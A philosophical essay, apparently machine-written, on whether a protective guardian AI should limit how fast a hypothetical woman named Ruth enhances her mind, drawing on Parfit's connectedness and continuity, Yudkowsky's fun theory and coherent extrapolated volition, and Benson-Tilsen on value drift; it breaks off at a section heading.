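# Gradual or rapid enhancement: should a protective AI limit how fast people change, so that their values survive?

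## What it means to change slowly and keep one's values

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a person's mental capacities above what they would otherwise have been, such as a brain implant that doubles their memory. A more distant possibility is self-modification, in which people deliberately redesign their own minds, perhaps including their motives. Someone who did this could become far more intelligent and no longer care about anything they cared about before. One natural response is to go slowly. If changing slowly preserves people's values, a guardian (an AI that shares human aims and is strong enough to prevent catastrophes and enforce rules on everyone) might have reason to hold people to a slow pace.

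Ruth, a hypothetical forty-year-old, teaches chemistry, plays the viola in an amateur quartet and looks after a brother who cannot live alone. She could gain the same greatly enhanced mind overnight, while she sleeps, or through a hundred years of alterations. The guardian can forbid the overnight route and leave the other open.

Both routes end in the same mind, so it is not obvious what the guardian would gain by slowing Ruth down. If that mind has no interest in her brother or the viola, she loses both attachments either way, and taking a century only postpones the loss. Postponing it is worth something, since her brother would have her company for the rest of his life. But a speed limit can save her values in the long run only if going slowly changes where she ends up.

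Some changes in what Ruth cares about would be no loss. Value drift is change in what a mind cares about that it did not choose and would not have endorsed beforehand. Growth is change that the mind endorses on reflection, both before and after it happens. Ruth would probably be glad to hear today that she will come to love some late quartets that bore her now, but not that she will wake up bored by her brother, even if the new Ruth is content. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives a milder example, in which a 120-kilometre bike ride that means a lot to its rider now may look trivial to his enhanced future self. Growth is closely related to what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls extrapolated volition, which is what a person would want if they knew more, thought better and had developed further.

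The amount of change does not tell us whether it is a gain or a loss. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined hypnosis that removes his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and all memory of a wretched life. He would lose much of himself and count it a gain. He also imagined merging with another person, so that their opposed traits cancel out. If only socialism and a love of Wagner give a man's life meaning, and he merges with a Conservative who hates Wagner, the resulting person is tone-deaf and has no settled politics. Parfit thought this might be nearly as bad as death, while a different merger with just as much change might strike him as better than ordinary survival. In an earlier article, *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) remarked that only the very self-satisfied would regard a change in their desires as death.

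### Three senses of slow

A change can be slow because it happens in small steps, because there are long gaps between the steps, or because it goes no faster than the person can reflect on it. These often occur together, but they don't have to. Someone could undergo a thousand tiny alterations in one night, or one enormous operation every ten years. They could also spend a century on tiny, well-spaced alterations without once asking themselves whether they liked the direction. Pace, meaning the size of each step combined with the time between steps, can allow for reflection but can't ensure it.

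Philosophers have argued about step size and gaps mostly in connection with mind uploading, the transfer of a person from a brain to artificial hardware. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, supposes that silicon circuits doing exactly the same job replace 1% of a man's brain each month. After a hundred months no biological brain remains, and Chalmers finds it very plausible that the man has survived. Chalmers then shortens the process to hours, minutes and seconds. He sees no reason why a shorter period should make a difference in principle, although he grants that the case for an unbroken stream of consciousness weakens once large chunks are replaced at the same moment, and that instant replacement may be different. On this argument, survival depends much more on the size of the steps than on the speed of the process.

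Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, gives speed a larger role. He agrees that each step must be small, but adds that a new part needs time to become an established part of the whole. In his toy model, an object has 100 parts and a new part takes three units of time to become established. After ten units, an object that replaces one part per unit has 97 established parts. At five per unit it has 85, and at ten per unit it has 70. The faster the replacement, the more the object's next state depends on new parts and the less it depends on the object as it was. Weber thinks that ordinary things and people persist only if their next state still depends enough on their own past.

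Neither argument is about values. Chalmers stipulates that the circuits copy the function of the tissue they replace, so the man keeps his loves and loyalties however fast the replacement goes. But enhancement has to change function. At the end of his essay, Chalmers does consider such changes, and judges that a person could survive a complete overhaul of their cognitive system if it went one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. But Ruth could survive in this sense and still stop visiting her brother. Weber's model applies a little better to enhancement, since a new faculty plausibly needs time to settle in. Even a faculty that has settled in perfectly, though, may draw her away from him.

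### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit's two relations, psychological connectedness and psychological continuity, let us say what the slow route preserves. Both depend on direct psychological connections, which hold between an experience and the later memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, and between earlier and later stages of a lasting belief, desire or trait. Connectedness means that such connections hold, and it comes in degrees. Parfit calls it strong when the number of direct connections over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

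The difference is easiest to see with memory. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, considers a day he can no longer remember. He has no direct connection of memory to that day, but he still has continuity of memory with it if, on every day in between, he remembered the day before. A chain of such links can preserve continuity over any length of time, but it cannot do the same for strong connectedness. A man of sixty is continuous with himself at forty but only weakly connected to that earlier self.

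Now put numbers on Ruth's slow route. Suppose that 95% of the connections she has at the start of any year survive to the end of it, that new ones replace those she loses, and that old and new are equally likely to go. The figure is invented, and real minds surely lose some things more easily than others. After *n* years the share of her original connections still in place is 0.95ⁿ:

| Years | Share of original connections left |
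|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

Parfit's threshold applies to days, so the yearly loss has to be converted to a daily one, about one connection in seven thousand. Parfit speaks of perhaps several thousand connections between a person today and the same person yesterday, so Ruth would lose roughly one a day. The connections from each day to the next stay far above the threshold, so the chain holds for the whole century, although Ruth at the end shares almost nothing with Ruth at the start. If she instead goes from 100% to 21% in a single night, the connections over that day fall well below half the normal number and the chain breaks.

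Slowness does protect something, but less than one might hope, and the change doesn't have to be very slow. If Ruth keeps 60% of her connections on each of three successive nights, she has about 22% left after the third, yet she never falls below Parfit's threshold from one day to the next. Eight nights at 53% would change her as much as the slow route does in a hundred years. A guardian that cared only about continuity could ban the single leap and permit the same change over eight nights.

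We also can't tell from the arithmetic which connections survive, because it counts values the same way as every other kind of connection. The 21% that remain after thirty years might include her love for her brother and her feeling for music, while she loses habits and old memories, or they might just as well be things like her handwriting and her fear of wasps.

By Parfit's argument, continuity would not be enough if it were all that Ruth could keep. He asks the reader to imagine that in two days their only memories of experiences will be of tomorrow's. The overlapping chain of memory would be intact, but most people would still deeply regret the loss. Parfit could also cease to love everyone he now loves without any break in psychological continuity, and he would greatly regret that too. He wanted his life to have some unity, which required connectedness. The young Russian nobleman in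 one of his examples fears this kind of unbroken change, so he asks his wife to hold him to ideals that he expects to lose.

Parfit was less settled on how the two relations compare. In 1971 he suggested that connectedness was more important to survival, and *Reasons and Persons* at one point ranks it higher "both in theory and in practice". Later in the book he assumes that neither matters more. The ranking hardly affects the result for Ruth, because on any of these views a life can keep its continuity and still lose something she has good reason to want.

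Parfit also described a race of people with everlasting bodies whose direct psychological connections last about five hundred years. When one of them says they once explored the Himalayas, a listener cannot assume that the speaker remembers the trip, resembles the person who made it, or still has any of that person's plans. Gradual enhancement, if it continues for long enough, would make Ruth like them without any sudden change.

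Two further points count against making pace the target of regulation. First, on the narrowest version of Parfit's account, which he sets out but does not insist on, radical and unwanted changes break continuity of character when they come from direct tampering with the brain. This would presumably hold even if the tampering took a century. Second, *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) applies Parfit's ideas to people who hope to enhance themselves far beyond the human range. Weir argues that anyone who greatly values these psychological links has strong grounds to prefer enhancements that keep them as strong as possible, and so to avoid major changes in human nature. This is a reason to limit how far Ruth changes, but it applies to how fast she changes only if speed affects how much she loses along the way.

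### Why slowness might still help

It may well do so. Outside the thought experiment, the two routes are not guaranteed to end in the same place, and there are at least five reasons to expect someone who changes slowly to end up somewhere better. Each reason can be tested against cases.

Changing slowly gives people time to notice errors. If Ruth stops telephoning her brother a month after a single alteration, she and her friends will suspect that alteration, but if she had received ten thousand overnight, they would have no idea where to look. This works only if the fault appears before the next step and somebody is watching for it. Yearly steps are too fast to catch a fault that takes ten years to appear.

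Changing slowly also lets Ruth consent at each step to becoming something fairly close to what she already is, and she can stop. If she changed overnight, she would consent only once, to a mind she cannot picture. The weakness of the slow route is that the woman who agrees to the sixtieth step is a product of the previous fifty-nine, so although her consent is real, she may no longer be speaking for Ruth as she was at forty.

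The brain may need time to adjust, much as Weber's new parts need time to settle into place. We need evidence about brains, rather than philosophical argument, to learn how much time that takes and whether a brain that has adjusted keeps its old attachments.

Changing slowly might let people undo their changes. In his 1971 article, Parfit suggested that two people thinking of merging could try it first to make sure that their characters were compatible, and a cautious enhancer could do something similar. But people can go back only if there is a way to restore their earlier state and they still want to return to it, and a slower pace doesn't provide either. A long gap can even make going back worse, because if Ruth reverses an alteration after ten years, she may lose whatever she has built on it.

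The last reason is that Ruth could change alongside other people. Much of what she values is her relationships, and if her brother, her pupils and the quartet develop at about her rate, those relationships have a chance to develop too. Because this depends on relative speed, she could outgrow everyone even by changing slowly if they didn't change at all, whereas a town that changed together overnight would avoid the problem. She can't ensure that others keep pace just by being careful herself, so of the five reasons, this one most directly supports a rule that binds everyone.

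## Yudkowsky's fun theory: why upgrading a brain is hard, and how fast a good life should improve

Giving a brain time to adjust to an alteration only helps if the brain can adjust. In his January 2009 essay *Growing Up is Hard*, Yudkowsky argued that it often can't. The essay is part of a series on fun theory, his name for the study of what would make a very long and much-enhanced life worth living. Elsewhere in the series he asks how quickly such a life should get better, and his reasons for preferring one pace to another are quite different.

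### A brain whose parts depend on one another

Yudkowsky thinks that enlarging one region of the brain is unlike adding a processor to a cluster of computers, because it can alter what a person notices and feels. He follows Terrence Deacon's book *The Symbolic Species* in holding that a region's relative size matters because it affects which signals dominate. Our ancestors' frontal cortex grew a great deal on the way from something like a chimpanzee to a human, but he thinks people misunderstand what that growth did if they infer that a still larger one might produce something better than a human.

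Williams syndrome is his example of a shifted balance. People with the condition lack a stretch of chromosome 7. They struggle with simple shape problems and may never learn arithmetic, but they often speak early and have large vocabularies. As children they are extremely sociable and don't show the usual fear of strange adults. On Deacon's account, the back of their cortex is smaller than normal but their frontal lobes are not, so frontal signals, including some social emotions, have too much influence. Readers of the essay questioned parts of this. One suggested that people with the syndrome talk well because talking is the one skill they can practise, but granted that this would not explain the missing fear. Another said that they make characteristic grammatical errors and learn new languages no faster than other people. But if Deacon is even roughly right, changing the brain's proportions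 can alter whom a person trusts and warms to, which is very close to altering what they value.

Yudkowsky's second example is psychosis. Evolution has tested the human brain over thousands of generations, but he argues that testing makes a system robust to the conditions that came up in the tests, and only sometimes to others. A brain can lose a neuron without harm, but a slight excess of dopamine or a slight shortage of glutamate (the two main hypotheses he had found for its cause) may be enough to convince an ordinary student that everyone around him belongs to a conspiracy.

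Yudkowsky's general claim is that each part of the brain evolved in an environment made up of the other parts, so altering one part puts its neighbours in conditions they did not evolve to handle. The first alteration may work anyway, but the second is made to a brain already outside the conditions it evolved for, and by the sixth the brain may be unable to tolerate any more change.

To use invented numbers, if every alteration had a 5% chance of breaking something, Ruth would have a 74% chance of getting through six unharmed. If the risk rose by five points each time, from 5% for the first to 30% for the sixth, her chance would be about 31%. Neither result depends on the time between alterations. Waiting ten years before the sixth would help only if her brain regained some tolerance in the meantime, or if somebody used that time to find out what the fifth had done.

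One reader thought brains would recover from such changes. People with severe brain damage sometimes learn to compensate, and brains put disused regions to new uses, so someone might safely add a little frontal cortex every few years. This is a good argument for spacing alterations out, but it mostly gives us reason to expect that Ruth's abilities would recover, and her attachments might not.

### Trial and error, or an AI that adjusts everything together

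Yudkowsky leaves open the possibility of enhancement and describes two ways to attempt it. People could alter themselves by trial and error, restoring an earlier backup when something went wrong. They would need to become clever enough to improve their methods before their brains could tolerate no more changes. Alternatively, they could first build an AI with a clean, modular design that could revise itself many times, with each revision guaranteed to be correct. This AI would know what they would want if they understood the possibilities. Whenever it upgraded one part of a brain, it would also adjust the five parts that depended on that part and the twenty that depended on those.

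The AI would look for a gradual path to greater intelligence, partly to keep the person sane and partly so that it would not "effectively erase you and replace you with someone else". Yudkowsky assumes that making someone a hundred times as smart in a single step would amount to replacing them. On Parfit's account, whether it did would depend on how many psychological connections survived the change.

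Most of the safety on this route comes from making the upgrade and its twenty-five adjustments at the same time, because any of them alone could leave the brain out of balance. If a guardian allowed Ruth only one alteration a year, she would spend twenty-five years with brain parts that didn't fit together. A rule about pace would have to count the whole package as one step, even though it is much larger than any single alteration.

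Readers doubted that even an AI could offer the guarantees Yudkowsky had in mind. One argued that no intelligent system could predict its own response to everything, because there are known limits on what can be proved about programs. Yudkowsky answered that those limits concern arbitrary programs. No method can tell, for every possible program, whether it outputs 5, but we still know that 2 + 3 = 5, and a designer can stick to code they understand. The reply was stronger than the original objection and applied Yudkowsky's own point about brains to the AI. A new component may do exactly what its designer proved it would do and still make the whole system worse once it interacts with everything else.

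He also warns that some forms of madness might take a while to become visible, so a short trial on a copy of the person would not be enough, and that people whose goals shifted only a bit at a time might never notice. Waiting a long time between alterations would help expose the madness. It would help much less with detecting changed goals, because the person checking them would have changed too, and small errors can add up. A sudden change has an advantage over a gradual one here, since everyone who knew Ruth would notice if she stopped caring about her brother overnight.

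### Changing emotions

A day later, in *Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky (2009) discussed a change that is easy to name but very hard to specify, a man becoming a woman in brain as well as body. Changing the body alone would require new maps of sensation and movement, and a master of martial arts would have to relearn the art unless an AI rewrote his skills. Yudkowsky writes that if his own brain changed completely overnight, he would not call the woman who woke up "me".

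The gradual version also has problems. Evolution produced working male and female brains, but no proven designs in between, so somebody would have to design the intermediate stages and make sure each one was a coherent mind. Memory is another problem, because the woman would no longer have the circuits that recorded the man's experiences. To let her look back on his life with any sympathy, the designer might have to keep both sets of circuits and build a brain that could switch between them, a kind of brain no human has ever had.

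Ruth's hundred years raise the same difficulty. On the slow route she would have a long series of minds that nobody has had before, and each must be able to teach chemistry and look after her brother until the next alteration, while the overnight route skips them all. Yudkowsky notes that a sex change is in one way close to the best case, since we know that the resulting mind works and that society has a place for it. Ruth has no such assurance about the mind she would end up with.

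In the same essay, Yudkowsky argues that identity can't be measured by simply counting changes. When he shuts his eyes to sneeze, billions of neurons in his visual cortex change their activity, but he remains the same person. His example shows a weakness in the calculation of surviving connections, which gives every connection the same weight.

A reader who had transitioned from male to female disputed the premise of the example. She argued that nobody has a complete picture of how biology produces gendered behaviour, and that gender identity works like any other social identity. If she is right, Yudkowsky overstates how much of the brain would have to change in this case, although intermediate stages remain a problem for any change that needs new circuits. Another reader held that identity is not an objective fact, so anyone who wants to try such a change can decide that the new person is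 still them. That may resolve the worry that the original person would be replaced, but their values could still be lost.

Yudkowsky thinks that emotions are among the most dangerous things to alter, because someone who makes the wrong change will not want to change back. Even a person who had planned a temporary change might ask why they should honor their earlier self's wish to reverse it. He doesn't want people's emotions to stay exactly as they are forever, but he expects random replacements to be bad on average, and he ends by asking what distinguishes good emotional changes from bad ones. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary, reprinted in *SEQ RERUN: Changing Emotions* (2013), creating new emotions is best done with superintelligent help, and "slowly and conservatively even then". The help is the first requirement because going slowly doesn't provide a way to distinguish good changes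 from bad ones.

### Why evolution has not already done it

Yudkowsky raised the same concern about hidden drawbacks much earlier, in *Algernon's Law* (1996), which proposed that any simple major enhancement to human intelligence must be a net evolutionary disadvantage. If such an enhancement had no serious drawbacks, natural selection would probably have found it already. The law is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*.

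The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg developed the idea into a test in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). One should ask why humans have not already evolved to have a proposed enhancement. Conditions may have changed since our ancestors' time, the enhancement may serve people's values but reduce their reproduction, or evolution may have had no way to produce it. If no such explanation applies, one should suspect a hidden drawback. Yudkowsky's example in *Growing Up is Hard* is a drug that improves memory by raising levels of acetylcholine. If more acetylcholine is simply better, it is odd that the brain doesn't already produce more. Perhaps the user fills up a limited memory or forgets something else.

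Yudkowsky listed exceptions to his law from the start, and one matters a good deal for how fast people should change. Engineers could design a package of alterations that are each harmful alone but compensate for one another. Evolution would need eons to assemble such a package, because natural selection tends to weed out the harmful pieces before they can combine. Someone who enhances herself one small step at a time, and keeps only the steps that help, has much the same problem. She may never reach the good package, or she may settle for a worse alternative that she can reach through steps that each help.

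Several readers thought the evolutionary argument was now much weaker because the limits on our ancestors no longer apply. Caesarean sections mean that a baby's head no longer has to fit through the birth canal, and food is no longer scarce for many people. One reader claimed that nearly every proposed enhancement uses more resources than a Stone Age human could spare, which would explain why it hadn't evolved. Another replied that using more energy still has a drawback, because the by-products of metabolism seem to contribute to ageing.

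These points may explain why evolution stopped where it did, but they do not show that the rest of the brain would cope if enhancement went further. In a later discussion of human enhancement, one participant recalled experiments in which researchers made the neural stem cells of mice divide more times than usual. The mice grew larger brains with badly disordered cells, and they were unusually antisocial and aggressive. This account is secondhand, but it describes the outcome Ruth has most reason to fear, in which extra brain tissue comes with a different attitude to others.

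The economist Robin Hanson suggested a way to avoid the problem of balance. If every part of the brain were sped up by the same factor, or neurons were added everywhere in the same proportion, the parts should still fit together. He argued that evolution faced limits on both speed and size, so the fact that it didn't produce faster or larger brains isn't evidence that they would be harmful. Others replied that the brain has no single clock to speed up. Its timing comes from the firing of many neurons, and learning may depend on the time between events in the outside world, which would not speed up with the brain. Adding neurons is also complicated, because the long fibres between regions have further to go in a larger brain and become relatively scarce. Proportional scaling is probably safer than enlarging the frontal cortex alone, but the resulting brain can still be poorly matched to its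 surroundings, including other people.

The objection closest to Ruth's case came from a reader who said that everyone's goals change throughout their lives anyway, and that people tend to be happy about it because their goals have improved by their new standards. A critic answered that ordinary change seldom produces a psychotic sadist, and hardly ever one with superhuman powers. Another said that the later person's contentment doesn't justify the change. If you deleted your intelligence, you wouldn't regret it afterwards, but that is no reason to do it now. That seems right, but the objection does show that Ruth can't treat her present values as a fixed standard, since forty years of ordinary life have already revised them.

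### Benson-Tilsen on value drift

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has taken up these questions more recently. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*, he is a mathematician who spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute working on how to stop AI from destroying humankind. He concluded that he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and now wants to help bring about people who are. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) sets a target of seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. It compares several methods and rates each for value drift, using what he calls made-up numbers.

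Brain emulation, in which software reproduces a scanned brain, gets the worst rating. Benson-Tilsen gives two reasons. The structures beneath the cortex have a lot to do with what people value, and they would be harder to model accurately than the cortex because they are more varied. Engineers would also use trial and error to fill in the details they couldn't copy. The emulation might then think well but have distorted values, because the engineers would be checking how well it thinks.

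In reply to a reader who asked how anyone could raise intelligence while preserving values, he argued that methods other than AI have the advantage of starting with a human, including the body, the childhood and the older parts of the brain that shape human values. The skull limits how far one person can go. He also thought that people could control the rate of increase better than with AI, and that observers could watch what happened to the people involved. Adding prosthetic connections, transplanted neurons or favourable gene variants a few at a time should have a fairly continuous effect. This is one of the more practical arguments for gradual enhancement, because it depends on people being able to raise intelligence slowly and see the results.

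His main safeguard, however, is to limit how far enhancement goes. Some people are already about six standard deviations above the mean, so he considers seven or perhaps eight a modest extension, while fifteen might produce something like the disordered mice. When another reader feared that extreme intelligence would bring psychological trouble, he replied that the genetic change would be small. If people born with 5,300 out of 10,000 relevant variants are fine, he would be surprised if 5,350 caused major problems. He may be right, but his argument is about the amount of change and applies at any speed.

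It also matters who changes. Benson-Tilsen prefers germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell with many genetic variants that favour intelligence. Unlike Ruth, such a child would have no earlier values or attachments to lose. Her values might differ from other people's, which could be a serious problem.

Two later essays by Benson-Tilsen look at how intelligence and values affect each other. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), on human intelligence amplification (HIA), argues that even values depend on understanding, and that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks that more brainpower might help with. On this view, some changes in an enhanced person's values would be improvements the person could not see before, so they would count as growth if the earlier self could come to endorse them. *HIA and X-risk part 2* collects reasons amplification might do harm, though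 Benson-Tilsen does not believe all of them as stated. One is that abilities might grow out of balance. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength and self-control might do little damage, but the strength alone would be a disaster.

Another reason on his list is that changing one's values for the better may depend less on clever ideas than on time. People need time to act on their stated values, examine where those conflict with what they implicitly want, and decide what they care about. He has society's response to AI in mind, but the point also applies to one person. An operation might double Ruth's ability to solve problems without shortening the months she would need to decide whether to give up the quartet. This favours matching the pace of enhancement to the pace of her reflection.

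### How fast a life should improve

Even if an AI had solved all these problems and could enhance Ruth at any speed without changing what she cares about, there might still be a best speed. In *Continuous Improvement*, another essay from January 2009, Yudkowsky starts from the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to get used to good fortune. Early studies found that within a few years or even months of winning, lottery winners were not much happier than average. He hesitates to remove this tendency, partly because good events may get some of their quality from comparison with less good ones. So he asks whether a life could improve faster than a person gets used to the improvements.

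The answer depends on whether people need a fixed amount of improvement each year or a fixed percentage. Yudkowsky gives some reasons to think it might be a percentage. According to the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, we notice proportional differences in a stimulus, so a bright light has to brighten by more than a dim one before anyone can tell. Larger brains may also form larger memories, and a mind that has to assimilate its own memories might need to grow in proportion to its size.

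Steady percentage growth soon produces enormous quantities. Yudkowsky imagines a brain that records pleasure as a number in the common 64-bit format, which can represent values up to about 10³⁰⁸. If the pleasure grew by 10% a year, it would exceed that limit in less than 7,500 years. He also doubts that writing down a larger number would make a pleasure greater, so he considers whether a better life needs a bigger brain.

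Suppose, generously, that the value of a life grows as the cube of the size of the brain, so that a brain twice as large supports a life eight times as good. If value must rise by 2% a year, it grows tenfold in about 116 years (1.02¹¹⁶ ≈ 10). The brain grows tenfold when value grows a thousandfold, which takes three times as long, or about 350 years. The observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even a brain that started as a single atom would need all of them after eighty tenfold increases, or about 28,000 years.

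Yudkowsky's figure starts from a single atom. A human brain already contains about 10²⁶ atoms, so Ruth would have only fifty-four tenfold increases left, which would last her about 19,000 years even if she had the universe to herself. Sharing the universe with ten billion others who grew at the same rate would shorten that by 3,500 years.

Adding a fixed amount each year gives a very different result. The next table compares the brain Ruth would need for a 2% annual rise in value with one that gains the equivalent of a present-day human brain each year.

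| Years | Size needed for 2% more value a year | Size after adding one brain's worth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 brains | 101 brains |
| 1,000 | about 740 brains | 1,001 brains |
| 10,000 | about 5 × 10²⁸ brains | 10,001 brains |

The fixed addition requires more resources than percentage growth for the first thousand years. After that, percentage growth requires more and soon becomes impossible to supply, whereas a mind that added one brain's worth a year would take around 10⁵⁴ years to use up the same atoms. Its life would improve every year by a shrinking percentage, which would stay above 2% for roughly the first 150 years and fall to about 0.3% after a thousand. Yudkowsky thinks that minds growing this way could last until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology, and could have children too. If both the size of each mind and the number of minds grow linearly, their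 total demand grows as the square of time, while the volume they could reach by expanding at the speed of light grows as its cube. A reader objected that physics limits the information in a sphere according to its surface area rather than its volume. That would leave much less room, but the supply would still grow as the square of time.

The calculation is a reason to be content with slow improvement, but it applies whether or not a person's values change. If Ruth forgot her brother and came to love only chess, she would still need the same atoms at the same rate.

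It also assumes that the amount of matter limits the amount of value, which Hanson disputed. He had pointed out that an investment earning 2% a year for 12,000 years would grow by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰. When Yudkowsky observed that the universe does not contain that many atoms, Hanson replied that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. Yudkowsky had some sympathy for this, since a memory card holding the answers to certain very hard mathematical problems might be worth an astonishing amount. But he doubted that anyone could enjoy its contents without vast computing power to understand them. If Hanson is right, the physical case for slow improvement largely disappears.

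Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) separates boredom as a feeling, which advanced technology could remove, from the question of whether a life is interesting. If Ruth could switch off the feeling, she would not need 2% a year to stay content. She might still have a reason to pace herself, if discovering something for the first time is valuable in itself and the supply of important discoveries is limited. Going through them in a decade would leave her fewer to look forward to. This reason, too, concerns how to spend a long life, and a person could accept it without any fear of losing her values.

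Yudkowsky is less cautious about the happiness set point, the level of happiness to which each person drifts back. Some studies of twins suggest that genes largely fix it. He usually prefers to improve the environment before altering the mind, but if no improvement in circumstances can make a lasting difference, he would delete the set point "without a qualm". One reader was appalled. They had a low baseline and credited it with making them create things and think of interesting ideas. He and the reader disagreed, before any change was made, about whether it would take away something worth keeping, and making the change slowly would not have settled that.

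### Tempting offers and predictable rules

Two further essays from the series discuss what a powerful AI should offer people. In *Devil's Offers* (2008), Yudkowsky worries about a society where one lapse of willpower in a very long life could lead to permanent addiction or a botched edit of one's own brain. People there would have to be constantly vigilant, which might not be much fun. He questions whether a superintelligence helps people by offering them dangerous temptations they would never have encountered on their own.

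This supports keeping the overnight route away from Ruth, at least for now. One danger is that a botched edit might change what she cares about. But even if she never accepted the offer, she could reasonably object to having to refuse it every morning for a thousand years. A delay would help if she got better at judging such offers in the meantime. Otherwise, it would only postpone the need for vigilance.

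*Free to Optimize* (2009), by contrast, gives a reason to limit a guardian's interference. Yudkowsky begins with the legal principle that courts should follow precedent, which is partly meant to make the law predictable, so that people can plan around it even when a particular precedent isn't ideal. He thinks a good future might work similarly. People could live under better background rules than nature gave them and steer their own lives within those rules, without having to appeal to a god. He regards not wanting an outside power to control one's future as a serious part of morality. A guardian that examined each of Ruth's alterations and overruled the ones it disliked would be such a power, even if its judgement was excellent. She could, however, plan a life around a fixed limit that everyone knew in advance.

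## Coherent extrapolated volition: time for humanity to grow up

Someone would still have to choose the limit that Ruth planned her life around, and a poor choice might be very hard to undo. Several years before he wrote about fun theory, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a superintelligent AI should predict what humankind would want under better conditions and act on that prediction. He did not trust its programmers, himself included, to write the right rules at the first attempt. The proposal assumes an AI that can rewrite itself without losing its goal, and building one is a difficult problem of its own.

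Yudkowsky's main example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. To find Fred's volition, we imagine that he knows where the diamond is and ask what he would choose.

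Even then, we could help Fred by telling him about box B, letting him look inside both boxes, quietly moving the diamond, or letting him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. A guardian that knew Ruth would regret an overnight upgrade would likewise have several options besides forbidding it.

### What the AI would ask

The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. Knowing more covers cases like the diamond. Yudkowsky illustrates thinking faster with someone who plans to reach a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. He extends "thought faster" to cover thinking smarter and having more neurons, so it already includes a cognitive enhancement.

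Being more the people we wish we were is harder to explain. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred and that he made up the justification afterwards. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Losing the hatred would be growth, because Fred already wants to lose it and would later be glad he had.

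The clause about growing up together rules out predicting what each person would become alone. People change one another's minds, and some of their kindness comes from doing so. For Ruth, the AI's prediction would have to include years of conversation with her brother and the other members of the quartet.

The AI must then combine its predictions of what billions of people would want. It acts where their extrapolated wishes agree, and leaves options open where the future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made. It considers how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people share it, so a strong and clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. People's extrapolated volitions also determine which of their desires should count and how the AI should interpret the procedure, and might require replacing it with something else.

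### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky used three quantities, which he called ad hoc, to describe how far the AI could rely on an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best anyone can say is that someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it were.

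| Distance | How the present person would respond | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Would readily agree once someone explained | Fred wants box B |
| Medium | Would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious | Fred does not want to kill Steve |
| Long | Would find it incomprehensible | A future self places immense value on cheesecake, for no reason we can grasp |

Yudkowsky thinks human friends should normally stay at short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He would let an AI go further, since a genie that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it would not have helped him. On this view, a guardian may overrule Ruth only if it can predict her far better than her friends can.

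### Why "stop" counts for more than "go"

Yudkowsky thinks that distance, muddle and spread should weaken our future selves' positive instructions to the AI much faster than they weaken their warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will care enormously about cheesecake. That may be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with it today, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The AI would also need less agreement among people to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer everyone into such a range.

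Suppose Ruth asks the AI to make her ten times as intelligent by tomorrow morning, so that she can find a treatment for her brother. The AI first checks whether she has any facts wrong. If the upgrade would make her lose interest in her brother within a week, and she would withdraw her request on hearing this, then her case is like Fred's boxes, and at short distance she doesn't want the upgrade. If a much smaller upgrade would be enough to find the treatment, she might ask for that instead after another week's thought.

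Suppose that neither is true. The AI predicts a 70% chance that Ruth will still love her brother after the upgrade and can't narrow this down, so her volition has a lot of spread. It is also muddled if she would resent getting the upgrade as much as being refused it. Most of what the upgraded Ruth would value is at a long distance from the present Ruth. If the upgraded Ruth would recommend the upgrade for reasons that the present Ruth can't follow, the AI should be very reluctant to press it on her. If the upgraded Ruth would wish she had waited, the AI should take this seriously, even if her reasons are just as obscure.

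This protection has a serious gap because it relies on regret. If Ruth no longer loves her brother after the upgrade, she may be content, and then no future self will warn against it. The objection has to come from Ruth as she is tonight, once she knows what would happen. Her present self is a better judge of the kind of loss that a speed limit is supposed to prevent than her distant future selves are.

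Ruth's future selves could not stop her by themselves, because the AI acts on the volition of humankind. Many other people's extrapolated wishes would have to support refusing such requests. A ban on becoming ten times as intelligent overnight rules out a fairly small range of futures, whereas a rule that everyone must improve by 2% a year would force humanity into a particular one. The asymmetry therefore gives some support to forbidding dangerous leaps and much less to a universal timetable. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

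### A breathing space

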